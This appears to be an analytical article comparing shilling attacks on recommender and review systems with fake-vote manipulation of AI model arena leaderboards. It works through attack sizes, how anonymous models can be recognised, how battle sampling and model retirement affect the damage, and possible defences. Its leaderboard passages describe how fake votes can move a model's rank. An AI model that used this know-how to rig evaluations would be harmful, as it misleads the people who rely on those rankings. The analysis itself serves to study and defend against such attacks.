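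Reweighting cut the largest gain from extra models from 15 places to 8, but it did not reduce the average gain, which rose slightly from 2.74 places to 2.81. It also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating. Fleisig and colleagues did not test it against fake votes. Judging from the formula, fake wins for low-ranked models would probably lose most of their effect, while a fake win for the leader would still count in full.

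## What did earlier research find about fake ratings in recommender and review systems?

Sellers faked opinions long before people ranked AI models by votes. In June 2001, Sony Pictures admitted that it had promoted new films with quotes from critics who didn't exist. Lam and Riedl mention this case in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), along with abuse of Amazon's recommendations and eBay members who bought good feedback.

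Researchers call attacks on recommender systems "shilling", after the shill, a seller's accomplice who poses as an ordinary customer. In a push attack, the attacker tries to make the system recommend a target item to more people, and in a nuke attack, to fewer. Most experiments work like the later leaderboard simulations, except that researchers add fake users instead of fake votes.

### How a fake user changes other people's recommendations

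A user-based recommender predicts how much you will like a film from the ratings of people whose tastes resemble yours. It compares your past ratings with everyone else's, picks the most similar users who have rated the film, and averages their opinions. In the version that Lam and Riedl tested, the predicted rating of user $u$ for item $i$ is

$$\hat r_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v}|w_{u,v}|}$$

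Here $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating, $w_{u,v}$ is the correlation between the ratings of users $u$ and $v$, and the sums run over the 20 most similar users who have rated the item. Subtracting each neighbor's own average $\bar r_v$ corrects for users who rate everything highly.

Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, show how fake users can change a prediction, using the example of a book site with a reader called Alice and seven other users. The user most similar to Alice, with a correlation of 0.94, gave a book by an author called Eve two stars out of five, so the site predicts that Alice would also give it two. Eve then adds three fake users. One of them matches Alice's ratings perfectly and gives Eve's book five stars, which raises the prediction for Alice to five. The site in this example bases its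 prediction on only the most similar user. One fake profile has less effect on a site that averages over the 20 most similar users, unless few real users have rated the book.

A fake profile therefore needs an extreme rating for the target and filler ratings that make the profile resemble real users, so that the recommender takes it into account. Researchers usually express the size of an attack as the number of fake profiles divided by the number of real ones. This ratio differs from a share of votes, because one profile may contain a handful of ratings or thousands.

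O'Mahony, Hurley, Kushmerick and Silvestre published one of the first analyses of fake ratings in recommender systems in 2004. Lam and Riedl describe it as showing that fake users could both promote ("push") and demote ("nuke") items in a user-based recommender. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues explain in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* that these fake users were copies of real profiles with a high rating for the target item added. The attack showed that user-based recommendation was unstable, but few attackers could copy a site's private records.

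O'Mahony and his co-authors also noticed that short profiles did poorly against recommenders that discount similarities based on few shared ratings. Lam and Riedl's version of this discount gives a similarity its full weight only if two users have rated at least 50 of the same items. If they have ten in common, the similarity gets a fifth of that weight.

### Twenty-five fake users among 7,463

Lam and Riedl used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran at the University of Minnesota. The data contained 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users, on a scale from one to five. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, who rated every film and gave the highest or lowest rating to 22 target films.

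In the random attack, the filler ratings varied around 3.6, the average of all ratings. In the average attack, they varied around each film's own average, which MovieLens and other sites published. The table shows how far each attack moved the predicted ratings of the target films. It also includes results for an item-based recommender, which compares films instead of users.

| Recommender and attack | 25 profiles | 50 profiles | 100 profiles |
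|---|---|---|---|
| User-based, average push | +1.03 | +1.19 | +1.30 |
| User-based, random push | +0.50 | +0.67 | +0.83 |
| User-based, average nuke | −0.66 | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| User-based, random nuke | −0.42 | −0.59 | −0.76 |
| Item-based, average push | +0.36 | +0.43 | +0.47 |
| Item-based, random push | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Item-based, average nuke | −0.33 | −0.35 | −0.36 |
| Item-based, random nuke | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.09 |

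The first 25 fake profiles had most of the effect. Going from 25 to 100 raised the effect of the average push on the user-based method by only a quarter, and Lam and Riedl didn't test fewer than 25. This may be partly because 25 fake users can already fill all 20 places among a person's neighbors, so adding more changes little. That can't be the only reason, because the results hardly changed when Lam and Riedl repeated some of the tests with 500 neighbors. If anything, the larger group was easier to manipulate.

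The attacks changed recommendation lists more than they changed ratings. Before the attack, the user-based method placed an average of 0.57 of the 22 target films in a user's top 40. After an average push with 25 profiles, the figure was about 8, and with 100 profiles it was between 11 and 12. Lam and Riedl chose a list of 40 because half of MovieLens users' searches for recommendations ended by the 40th film.

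Nuke attacks had less room to change this measure because the site already rarely recommended the target films. With 100 profiles, the average nuke cut the films' appearances by about 75%. In the item-based system, the random nuke slightly raised the predicted ratings instead of lowering them, and Lam and Riedl weren't sure why.

These attacks added few users but many ratings. Twenty-five fake profiles equal 0.3% of the 7,463 real users, but each fake profile rated 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated 134. The 25 profiles therefore added about 85,000 ratings, increasing the total in the file by 8.5%, and 100 profiles increased it by 34%. Lam and Riedl did not try to hide the attacks, and they note that a site could detect them by looking for users with unreasonably many ratings.

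A site that watched only its overall accuracy could still miss the attacks. They distorted only 22 of 3,404 films, so the average prediction error never grew by more than 0.023 points. A MovieLens user who was convinced that people were shilling new films partly inspired the study. The researchers looked hard for signs of shilling on MovieLens, their own site, and found none.

### Films with few ratings

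The 22 target films had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each. Under the average push with 100 profiles, the user-based recommender's lists changed most for the films with the fewest ratings, and the number of ratings accounted for 87% of the variation between films. The formula suggests this is because only people who have rated a film can be its neighbors. If a film has seven honest ratings, at most seven of its 20 neighbors can be honest, and fake users can take the other 13 places.

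The evidence is narrower than it appears from that figure. A film's number of ratings did not predict how far its predicted rating moved, and it made no clear difference to the item-based recommender's lists. Popular, well-liked films may also have gained less because some lists already included them. Lam and Riedl still recommend giving new items some initial ratings from critics or trusted volunteers to protect them, because new items have few ratings and sellers especially want to promote them.

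### Why item-based recommenders held up better

An item-based recommender starts from the films you have already rated and asks which of them resemble the new one. Its prediction is a weighted average of your own ratings:

$$\hat r_{u,i}=\frac{\sum_{j}s_{i,j}\,r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j}|s_{i,j}|}$$

The weight $s_{i,j}$ measures how similarly people have rated films $i$ and $j$. A fake user can change these similarities, but not your ratings. So if you have never given a film more than four stars, no number of fake profiles can raise your predicted rating for the target above four. This helps explain why, after the strongest push on Lam and Riedl's item-based recommender, each user's top 40 contained an average of less than one target film.

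In 2005, Mobasher and colleagues showed that attackers could avoid much of this protection by aiming at one group of people instead of everyone. In their segment attack, fake users give top ratings to the target and to a few films the group is known to like, and the lowest rating to everything else. The recommender then treats the target as similar to films that people in the group have rated highly.

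The low filler ratings matter because the method measures each rating from the user's own average. Suppose a fake user gives four films five stars and fifty films one star. That user's average is 1.3, so each five-star rating is 3.7 above it. To compare two of those four films, the recommender multiplies their ratings' distances from the average, so this profile contributes 3.7 × 3.7, or about 14. A real user with an average of 3.6 who gave both films five stars would contribute only about 2. One fake profile can therefore add about as much to the similarity between two films as seven real fans.

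Williams and colleagues tested this on a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They targeted users who had given four or five stars to at least three of five horror films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. About ten fake profiles, or 1% of the number of users, raised the target film's predicted rating in the item-based system by 0.6 points for these users. That is a larger increase than Lam and Riedl's 100 average profiles produced across all users, though the two datasets differ too much for a close comparison.

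The same researchers also tried a recommender that sorts users into groups with similar tastes and then predicts from the groups. It was more robust against small attacks, and the damage leveled off once the fake profiles exceeded 5% of the real ones, whereas the damage to the item-based method kept growing.

The group's larger study, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), concluded that both user-based and item-based recommenders are highly vulnerable to particular attacks. It also found the item-based method far more robust overall, according to a passage that software engineer Greg Linden quotes in *Attacking recommender systems* (2007). These conclusions are compatible because an item-based system resists attempts to promote a film to everybody, but offers much less protection against attempts to promote it only to horror fans.

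### How small can an attack be?

Mobasher and colleagues found that an average attack on a user-based recommender can be just as successful when each fake profile rates only a small subset of the films as when it rates them all. In the group's later tests on the 943-user file, the most effective version rated about 3% of the films, or roughly 50 per profile. Ten such profiles would add about 500 ratings, or 0.5%, to a file of 100,000.

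The choice of filler ratings can matter more than the number of profiles. On the same file, researchers added fake profiles equal in number to 2% of the real ones, with 100 ratings each. The target film reached the top ten for 3% of users when the filler ratings followed the films' averages, and for 65% when the researchers designed the profiles around the recommender's similarity formula.

| Attack | Fake profiles | Share of real users | Ratings per profile | Effect |
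|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl, average push, user-based | 25 | 0.3% | 3,404 | predicted rating up 1.03 |
| Lam and Riedl, average push, item-based | 100 | 1.3% | 3,404 | predicted rating up 0.47 |
| Williams and colleagues, segment push, item-based | about 10 | 1% | set for the greatest effect | up 0.6 among horror fans |
| Average push on the 943-user file, user-based | about 19 | 2% | 100 | in the top ten for 3% of users |
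| Push designed around the formula, same file | about 19 | 2% | 100 | in the top ten for 65% of users |

Data Skeptic's 2025 podcast page, *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, says that "as few as 500 fake profiles" can affect a user-based recommender and that item-based ones take significantly more. Lam and Riedl had already produced large effects with 25, and the figure of 500 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the system.

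Many recommenders now use graph neural networks, a newer method that treats users and items as points in a network and combines information from neighboring points. Mu, Liu and colleagues report in *Trust-GRS* that this combining step, along with a common training technique, makes such systems more vulnerable to fake profiles.

In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulate the smallest possible number of attackers, a single reviewer who submits just two ratings. They build on work by Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, who found that one malicious bot could influence a group indirectly by changing what a recommender showed to others.

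The cost of a fake profile also depends on what data the recommender learns from. A commenter on Linden's post noted that Amazon relied mainly on purchases, which cost more to fake than ratings. Linden pointed out that fake ratings in a personalized system reach only users who resemble the fake profiles, while manipulation of a single list of the most popular items reaches everyone. He therefore thought spammers had a stronger incentive to target such lists.

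### One early vote

In the shilling experiments so far, researchers used ratings from real people but only calculated what the recommender would have displayed. Nobody saw the altered recommendations, so the researchers couldn't measure how users would have responded.

Lam and Riedl thought that users might make the damage worse. They cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people who saw manipulated predictions tended to rate items closer to those predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. It isn't clear whether these people's opinions had changed or only the ratings they gave. Either way, their ratings would feed into the predictions shown to others.

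Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how much a single early vote could change later ones. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. The researchers randomly gave some new comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left a control group alone, so differences in quality couldn't explain any difference in later votes.

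A false up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average, according to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. With that average increase, a comment that would have scored eight would score ten. The bias began with the first person to see the comment, according to a passage quoted in *Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that a rating depends partly on the order in which earlier ones arrived.

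By contrast, other users corrected false down-votes. Muchnik and his co-authors attribute the difference to several causes. Both kinds of false vote changed some people's opinions and led more people to vote. Because users of this site tended to vote up anyway, the extra voters would add to a false up-vote but cancel a false down-vote. On a site where people mostly voted down, the asymmetry might be weaker or even reversed. The boost from a false up-vote also varied by topic and by whether the comment came from a friend or an enemy.

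### False popularity

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts made a much larger change to see how long false popularity would last. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), 12,207 people listened to and downloaded songs by unknown bands in an online music market. The researchers inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular and vice versa. They had reason to expect a response. As Fujisaki and Yang recount, the pair's earlier experiment with Peter Dodds had found that showing people what others chose made success more unequal and less predictable.

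For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the inverted order did not last for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered. A later sociology article, *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, describes how such a recovery could happen. If enough people ignore popularity and choose the better option, they give others a reason to choose it too, until it takes the lead.

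The song experiment is evidence of how long a distortion lasts, but not of how few votes can start one, because the researchers rewrote the entire ranking. The comment experiment is evidence that one vote can influence later voters. Both measured real people's behavior, unlike the shilling simulations.

In a 2016 study of hotels, Theodoros Lappas, Gaurav Sabnis and Georgios Valkanas showed that fake reviews can also influence a business's visibility online, according to Fujisaki and Yang's summary. Visibility differs from the behavior that the two experiments measured. A hotel that rises in a listing may attract more guests, some of whom will leave honest reviews, but its position doesn't show how many people will book or what they will think of their stay.

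## Can one reviewer with two ratings distort a whole rating system?

Most shilling simulations stop once the fake ratings have changed the recommendations. Fujisaki and Yang simulate what happens next on a site that displays average ratings. One fake reviewer submits two ratings, and the altered averages then influence which items honest users review. The attack does the most damage when the items have no earlier reviews, and it hardly affects the site's overall accuracy when each item already has ten.

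### How the simulation works

Each run has 50 items, which could be hotels or books. Every item has a true quality, drawn at random from a distribution centered on the middle of a five-star scale. An honest rating is this quality plus a random error, cut off at one and five stars. Other people's ratings influence which item an honest user reviews, but not the rating the user gives it.

At the start, every item has the same number of honest ratings, called seed reviews: none, two, five or ten. The attacker gives five stars to the item with the lowest true quality and one star to the item with the highest. Honest users then arrive one at a time and choose what to rate by a softmax rule. In its usual form, this gives an item $i$ with a displayed average of $r_i$ the probability

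$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{50}e^{\beta r_j}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the popularity bias, the tendency of well-rated items to attract more reviewers. Users are $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to choose an item as one with an average rating one star lower. Fujisaki and Yang used values of 1.5, 2.5 and 4, which make this factor about 4.5, 12 and 55. In some runs, up to half of the users were contrarians, who prefer lower-rated items by the same factor.

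The researchers compared three outcomes between runs with and without the attack. The first was overall error, measured as the square root of the average squared difference between each item's displayed average and its true quality. The other two were how many places the worst item rose in the final ranking and how many the best item fell.

The paper describes the later ratings inconsistently. In one passage, users choose items by popularity, but in another, each item receives a fixed number of ratings. If every item received the same number, popularity could not affect the final averages, because an average doesn't depend on the order of the ratings, and contrarians would make no difference. The results show that they do, so the later ratings probably followed popularity and only the total number of ratings was fixed.

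The paper also leaves out how many later ratings there were, how large the random errors were and how many runs went into each average, so nobody could reproduce the exact results from the text alone. The researchers promise to release their code and a supplement, but neither appears to be public yet.

### What one rating does to an average

The paper shows the size of the effects in charts and describes them only in words, but a small example gives a sense of scale. Suppose the worst item has a true quality of two stars and its $m$ seed reviews average exactly that. One fake five-star rating changes the average to

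$$\frac{2m+5}{m+1}$$

This assumes that the site displays a plain average, which *Aggregation processes in customer rating systems* calls the dominant method. The last three columns show how many times more likely users become to choose this item over any item the attacker left alone.

| Seed reviews | New average | Weak popularity bias (1.5) | Medium (2.5) | Strong (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 12 | 55 |
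| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Even a 12-fold increase can leave an item with little attention. If the other 49 items all averaged three stars, the worst item's share of visitors would rise from about one in 600 to one in 50, the same as every other item's. With no seed reviews, the fake rating alone determines the average, so the worst item displays five stars.

### Why ten reviews make such a difference

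Fujisaki and Yang found that the attack raised the overall error most when there were no seed reviews, however strong the popularity bias was. With two seed reviews per item the increase was much smaller, and with five or ten it was "close to negligible."

Much of this decline comes from how averages work. In the example, the fake rating moves the worst item's average by $3/(m+1)$ stars, and the overall error is calculated from the square of that distance. Suppose the displayed averages would be off by half a star without an attack, and the attacker moves the best item's average by the same amount as the worst item's. Before any later users arrive, the two fake ratings would raise the overall error by about 0.3 stars with no seed reviews, 0.04 with two, 0.01 with five and 0.003 with ten.

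The error would therefore drop steeply even on a site where users picked items at random. Measuring how much popularity adds to the damage would require comparing these runs with runs in which $\beta$ is zero, but the main results start at $\beta = 1.5$.

Overall error is also an average over all 50 items, so it doesn't show what happens to any single one. With five or ten seed reviews, the worst item still rose modestly in the ranking. Shifting an item's rating by a quarter of a star barely changes the site's accuracy, but it can move the item past several others with similar ratings.

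Field evidence supports the idea that early reviews matter most. *The Fateful First Consumer Review* (Park, Shin and Xie, 2021) compared vacuum cleaners sold by both Amazon and Best Buy. For more than 30% of the models, the first review was positive on one site and negative on the other. On the site where it was negative, the product later received fewer and worse reviews. The difference was still there after 36 months, and the gap in the number of reviews grew over time. These first reviews were presumably mostly honest, but a fake one in the same position could have the same effect.

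### One attacker or fifty

Ten seed reviews protect an item against a single attacker, but not necessarily against a group. If ten people each give five stars to an item with 20 seed reviews averaging two, the average rises to 3.0, just as it does when one person gives five stars to an item with two such reviews. The effect on the average depends on the ratio of fake to honest ratings, so a larger group can distort the rating of an item with more reviews.

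Lappas, Sabnis and Valkanas (2016), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Online Visibility*, studied such attacks using more than 2.3 million reviews of 4,709 hotels in 17 cities. They measured a hotel's visibility by combining its position in the ranking with the features travelers search for, such as a pool or free wi-fi. In certain markets, 50 fake reviews were enough for a hotel to overtake any competitor.

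The hotels averaged about 490 reviews each. For a hotel with that many reviews and a four-star average, 50 fake five-star reviews would raise the average by only 0.09 stars. Where many hotels have nearly the same rating, even that increase could move it up many places in the ranking.

Lappas and colleagues also describe a case with no honest reviews. In 2015, the Italian magazine *Italia a Tavola* listed an invented restaurant on TripAdvisor and used fake reviews to make it the top-ranked restaurant in its area. Because the restaurant did not exist, it had no real guests whose reviews could correct its rating.

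The attacker in Fujisaki and Yang's simulation also has the advantage of knowing the true best and worst items. On a site without seed reviews, no real visitor could learn this from the ratings. A seller might know that their own product is poor, but would find it harder to identify the best of 49 rivals. The simulated attacker also chooses the two items whose ratings can move the most. In the example, a five-star rating would shift an average item only two thirds as far as the worst item.

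### Does boosting work better than suppressing?

In the simulation, the attack raised the worst item more reliably than it lowered the best one. When an item has two seed reviews, a fake one-star rating lowers an average of 4.0 by one point, and a fake five-star rating raises an average of 2.0 by the same amount. Since the fake ratings have equal effects, the difference must come from what later users do.

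There is good reason to expect the opposite result. In *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2018), Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues analysed more than 80 million online ratings and found that highly rated items tend to attract more new ratings. These extra ratings correct an average that is too high, but an item whose average is too low gets few new ratings to correct it. As a result, average ratings are too low overall, especially for items with few ratings. By the same reasoning, the effect of a fake five-star rating should fade and that of a fake one-star rating should last, as the vacuum cleaner data also suggest.

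But boosting can be more effective than demoting when items have a few seed reviews. With two seed reviews each, the attacked items in the example both display 3.0. One more honest rating raises the best item to 3.25 and lowers the worst to 2.75. At medium popularity bias, this makes users almost twice as likely as before to choose the best item and about half as likely to choose the worst. So the best item recovers faster and faster, while the correction of the worst one slows down before it is complete.

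With no seed reviews, the outcome may depend on what the site displays for an unrated item, which Fujisaki and Yang don't specify. If it displays three stars, the worst item, now at five, would attract about three quarters of the first visitors at medium bias. Two honest two-star ratings would bring it down to three. The best item, at one star, would then attract only about one visitor in 7,000, so almost nobody would correct its rating, and the suppression would last much longer than the boost.

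If unrated items count as zero instead, both attacked items start above the other 48, and the one-star rating helps the best item by making it more visible. So the published result for the most fragile case could depend on the code's default value for unrated items.

Experiments and field data don't settle the question either. In Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment with comments, the effect of false up-votes lasted, while users corrected false down-votes. This agrees with the simulation, but probably for a different reason, since the false votes changed some people's opinions and the simulation doesn't allow for that. In *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025) modeled people whose ratings move toward the average they see, and found that the average may settle at different values depending on earlier ratings. A simulation without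 this influence could underestimate how long a fake rating has an effect.

The results for comments and vacuum cleaners may conflict partly because it is easier to give an opinion on a comment. Anyone can read a down-voted comment and vote it back up, but few people will buy a badly reviewed vacuum cleaner to find out whether the review was fair.

Lappas and colleagues found that, for hotels, either praising oneself or attacking competitors could be up to 40% more effective, depending on the setting. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, found that negative fake reviews in Apple's App Store moved the targeted apps up the charts. In the simulation, attention follows the average rating. An attacker who assumed the same of the App Store would have helped the apps they meant to harm.

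### Two ratings or many

Fujisaki and Yang call the attack with two ratings a sparse attack. They also tried a broad attack, in which the same reviewer rates many items, raising the bad ones and lowering the good ones. They report that broad attacks were consistently less harmful, but leave the comparison for the promised supplement. They attribute the result to broad attacks flattening the differences between items, which leaves smaller differences for popularity to amplify.

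This is plausible for the rank of the worst item. If the attacker gives five stars to every bad item, the worst one gains little on its neighbors because they rise too. A sparse attack raises only the worst item, so it gains more on them.

The claim about overall error is more surprising. Suppose all the items have true qualities between two and four stars and two seed reviews each, and a broad attacker gives five stars to every item in the lower half and one star to every item in the upper half. Each average then moves by at least two thirds of a star, which adds at least eleven times as much squared error as the sparse attack before later users arrive. The broad attack could end up less harmful only if later ratings removed nearly all of that extra error. That may have happened, or the simulated broad attack may have used milder ratings, but there is no way to tell without the figures.

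### Users who go against popularity

Contrarians reduced the damage. Most of the improvement in overall error came when their share rose from zero to 10%, and by 30% to 50%, adding more made little difference. They limited the rise of the worst item more than the fall of the best one. Their effect on the best item was weak and irregular once items had two or more seed reviews.

A small share of contrarians can have a large effect because an item with few ratings needs only a few honest ones to correct it. When there are no seed reviews, unrated items display three stars and popularity bias is medium, the best item, if rated one star, would at first attract about three quarters of the contrarians. If a tenth of all users are contrarians, about one visitor in 13 would rate it, compared with one in 7,000 without them. One honest four-star rating would raise its average from 1 to 2.5 and make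 it much more visible to ordinary users.

Contrarians probably do more to correct the worst item's false average after it starts to fall than before. Ordinary users then lose interest in the item, but contrarians become more likely to rate it and so complete the correction. Fujisaki and Yang explain the effect differently, suggesting that contrarians resist the item's false popularity. But avoiding the item can't lower its average, because only honest ratings can do that.

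Running the released code with half of the users as contrarians would be a simple check. The rule for choosing items then treats high and low averages alike, so if the true qualities and random errors are also symmetric around three stars, the best item should fall as far on average as the worst one rises. Any lasting difference would have to come from another part of the program, such as how it handles unrated items.

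It is unclear whether a tenth of real users behave this way. Fujisaki and Yang cite research by Berger and Heath showing that people may avoid products associated with groups they don't identify with. But someone who avoids a brand for that reason isn't necessarily looking for the one with the worst reviews. The simulated contrarians do seek out low ratings. At medium bias, they are 12 times as likely to choose an item as one rated a star higher.

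### Protecting items with few reviews

A site controls what people see, so it doesn't have to wait for contrarians to rate neglected items. Fujisaki and Yang suggest showing a wider range of items early on, and giving popularity little or no weight until an item has a minimum number of honest ratings. This would bring in ratings for neglected items without anyone having to prefer bad ones. The site would still have to decide which early ratings are honest, because any fake it missed would count toward the minimum.

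Another option is to start every item with artificial ratings. Ma, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design*, study this approach because one unlucky low rating can hurt a good new seller even when nobody is cheating. If the site counts a starting value of three stars as $w$ ratings, an item with $n$ real ratings averaging $\bar r$ displays

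$$\frac{3w+n\bar r}{w+n}$$

With a weight of ten, a fake first rating of five stars produces an average of 3.18 instead of 5. At medium popularity bias, users would then be about 1.6 times as likely to choose that item as an unrated one. If the site displayed the fake rating alone, they would be 148 times as likely.

The artificial ratings also lower the displayed scores of good new items. An item with ten honest ratings averaging 4.5 stars would display only 3.75. Giving the artificial ratings less weight would let good new items rise faster, but would give the first fake rating more influence.

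## Does shilling evidence predict how few votes a leaderboard attack takes?

Research on fake ratings helps to predict which models are easy to move, but not how many fake votes it takes to move them. Anyone who applies the older attack sizes to arena leaderboards has to assume four things:

- Fake votes change a leaderboard in the same way as fake ratings change a review site.
- Later users make the damage worse.
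- Honest votes weaken fake ones as quickly as honest ratings do.
- The most selective attack is the most efficient.

The assumption about honest votes holds up best, and the one about later users worst.

### Averages and fitted scores

On a site that displays plain averages, a fake rating affects only the item it is for. If that item has $m$ honest ratings averaging $\bar r$, a fake five-star rating raises the average by

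$$\frac{5-\bar r}{m+1}$$

On a leaderboard, a fake win over an equally strong opponent raises a model with $N$ honest votes by about $347/N$ points. Doubling the number of honest votes or ratings therefore roughly halves the effect of one fake. However, the effect of a fake rating also depends on the item's average, which the attacker can look up, while the effect of a fake vote depends on the strength of an opponent chosen by the site.

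A leaderboard also calculates all its scores together, so one vote can move models that weren't in the battle. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Bradley–Terry model needs battles to link every model to every other, directly or indirectly. Suppose only 100 evenly matched battles link a group of old models to a group of new ones. One fake vote in a battle between the groups would shift every model in one group by about 3.5 points relative to the other. Real leaderboards probably have far more links, but this effect can't occur when each item's score is a separate average.

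Personalized recommenders differ even more from leaderboards. A fake profile needs filler ratings to work, and it mainly affects the people it resembles. A leaderboard instead counts every accepted vote toward one ranking that everybody sees. An attacker may add honest-looking votes to get past the filters, but the fake votes would work without them.

### Choosing an item and waiting for a model

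A fake reviewer can go straight to a hotel's page, so each fake rating takes one visit. A leaderboard voter has to accept whichever pair of models the site draws. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, raising LLaMA-13B by one place took 126 fake votes but 10,000 battles.

Unlike a fake reviewer, a fake voter also has to recognize the model without seeing its name. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on ordinary prompts. For most of the freely downloadable models, more than 80% of the most confident guesses were right, compared with 40% to 50% for OpenAI's models. But a quarter of the answers in that test came from the target model. On a board that draws evenly from 129 models, only one answer in 129 would. With the same method and confidence level, the share of correct guesses would fall from 80% to about 9%. Attackers can do better by choosing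 their prompts.

### Can a leaderboard amplify fake votes?

In Fujisaki and Yang's simulation, users see the average ratings and mostly review the items that score well, so a false five-star average attracts reviewers. Arena's voters can't seek out the leader in a battle, because the site picks the models and hides their names, so a false rise in the ranking can't attract votes in the same way. The site's rules could still let a change in rank affect later votes.

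One possible route is the selection of models for battles. Singh and colleagues measured how often each company's models appeared between January and March 2025. The highest share of a day's battles for a single model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the small company Reka. These figures probably exaggerate the differences, because the highest of many noisy daily figures tends to be too high. They come from about 5,800 battles, or roughly 65 a day if the researchers collected them evenly.

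Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They argue that the uneven rates contradicted Arena's stated policy, and recommend returning to an earlier proposal by Arena's founders, which favored pairs with uncertain results. Arena confirmed in its reply that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience. Its April 2026 policy still favors new and leading models.

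A model that rises through fake votes may therefore appear in more battles. But most of the extra votes will be honest, and they will correct its score. Suppose a board collects 10,000 votes a day and a model already has 4,273. If the model appears in 34% of battles, its total will double in about 30 hours, which halves the effect of any earlier fake votes. If it appears in 3.3%, doubling takes 13 days. Showing the leading models more often thus makes a false rise shorter and a false fall longer, much as highly rated products attract the reviews that correct their ratings.

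An attack also takes fewer battles when the target model appears more often. In the simulation, it took 18,000 battles to cast the 322 fake votes that raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one place. It would take about 9,800 if Claude appeared in 3.3% of battles, and about 950 if it appeared in 34%.

### Retired models

Retirement could make a false score last much longer. Under the policy that Singh and colleagues describe, Arena could retire a model with at least 3,000 votes if more than three companies offered a model with a higher overall Arena score at the same price or less. If three companies already did, and a fourth company's model ranked just below the old one, fake votes that swapped the two could make the old model eligible for retirement. Once retired, it would receive no new honest votes to correct its score.

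Singh and colleagues don't report a case in which this happened. They found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles without notice, while the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Some of the 205 didn't meet the published conditions for retirement, so rank may have mattered less than the policy suggests. Arena replied that it would explain its retirement decisions more clearly and mark the affected models.

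Removing a model can also change the order of the others. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted all the battles of the most influential of 64 models, which made up 6.2% of the data. Of the 63 remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places. The drop in Kendall's tau corresponds to only about 29 of 1,953 pairs changing order, so most of the moves were small. On the six-model MT-bench data, deleting the most influential model removed 30% of the judgments but did not change the order of the other five.

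These deletions are more drastic than retirement on the live site, where Arena stops showing a retired model but keeps its old battles in the calculation. An attacker who causes a retirement therefore freezes that model's record but doesn't trigger the reshuffling that Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured.

### Famous models and better data

Voters may also recognize a famous model's style and favor it. Asking a model what it is often reveals its brand, but Arena discards votes when an answer mentions a model's name. The simulated attacks don't include honest voters whose preferences change when a model becomes famous.

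People probably choose well-known models more often for the ordinary chats that Arena turns into battles, so a higher rank could also bring a company's models extra honest wins through the same-company advantage. The effect should be small if Arena's correction for that advantage works.

Appearing in more battles also gives companies more data. Singh and colleagues trained a model with different amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% with none to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. Arena objected that this test has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. If the benefit is real, a company that raised its model's rank with fake votes could use the extra data to build a better model. That next model would win some of its votes on merit, but the company would need just as many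 fake votes to change the current model's rank.

### Ten reviews and 2,443 votes

With ten honest reviews per item, Fujisaki and Yang's attack had almost no effect on the overall error. Yet 126 fake votes moved LLaMA-13B up one place despite its 2,443 honest votes. Most of this contrast comes from comparing overall error with a single model's rank, so it is weak evidence that ten reviews protect a hotel better than thousands of votes protect a model.

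The reviewer adds one fake rating to an item's ten honest ones, an increase of 10%. The 126 fake votes add only 5.2% to LLaMA-13B's honest total. To add 10%, the attacker would have needed to cast 244 votes, slightly fewer than the 255 that raised the model two places.

The two results also use different measures of damage. Suppose the 50 items have true qualities spaced evenly between two and four stars, and each displayed average matches the true quality. A fake five-star rating raises the worst item by 0.27 stars. Neighboring items are 0.04 stars apart, so the worst item passes six others. By the earlier calculation, the whole attack would add only about 0.003 stars to the overall error.

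The leaderboard attack also looks harmless when measured by overall error. The 126 votes raise LLaMA-13B's score by about 18 points, or perhaps twice that because a win by the last-placed model is usually an upset. If the other 128 scores stay the same, overall error rises by at most 1.6 points, or about 3 if the effect is doubled. A three-point change in a model's score changes its chance of winning a battle by less than half a percentage point.

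Both attacks can therefore change a rank without changing the overall error much. With fake input equal to 10% of the honest input, the hotel would gain six places out of 50, while LLaMA-13B would gain one out of 129. By that comparison, the leaderboard is harder to manipulate.

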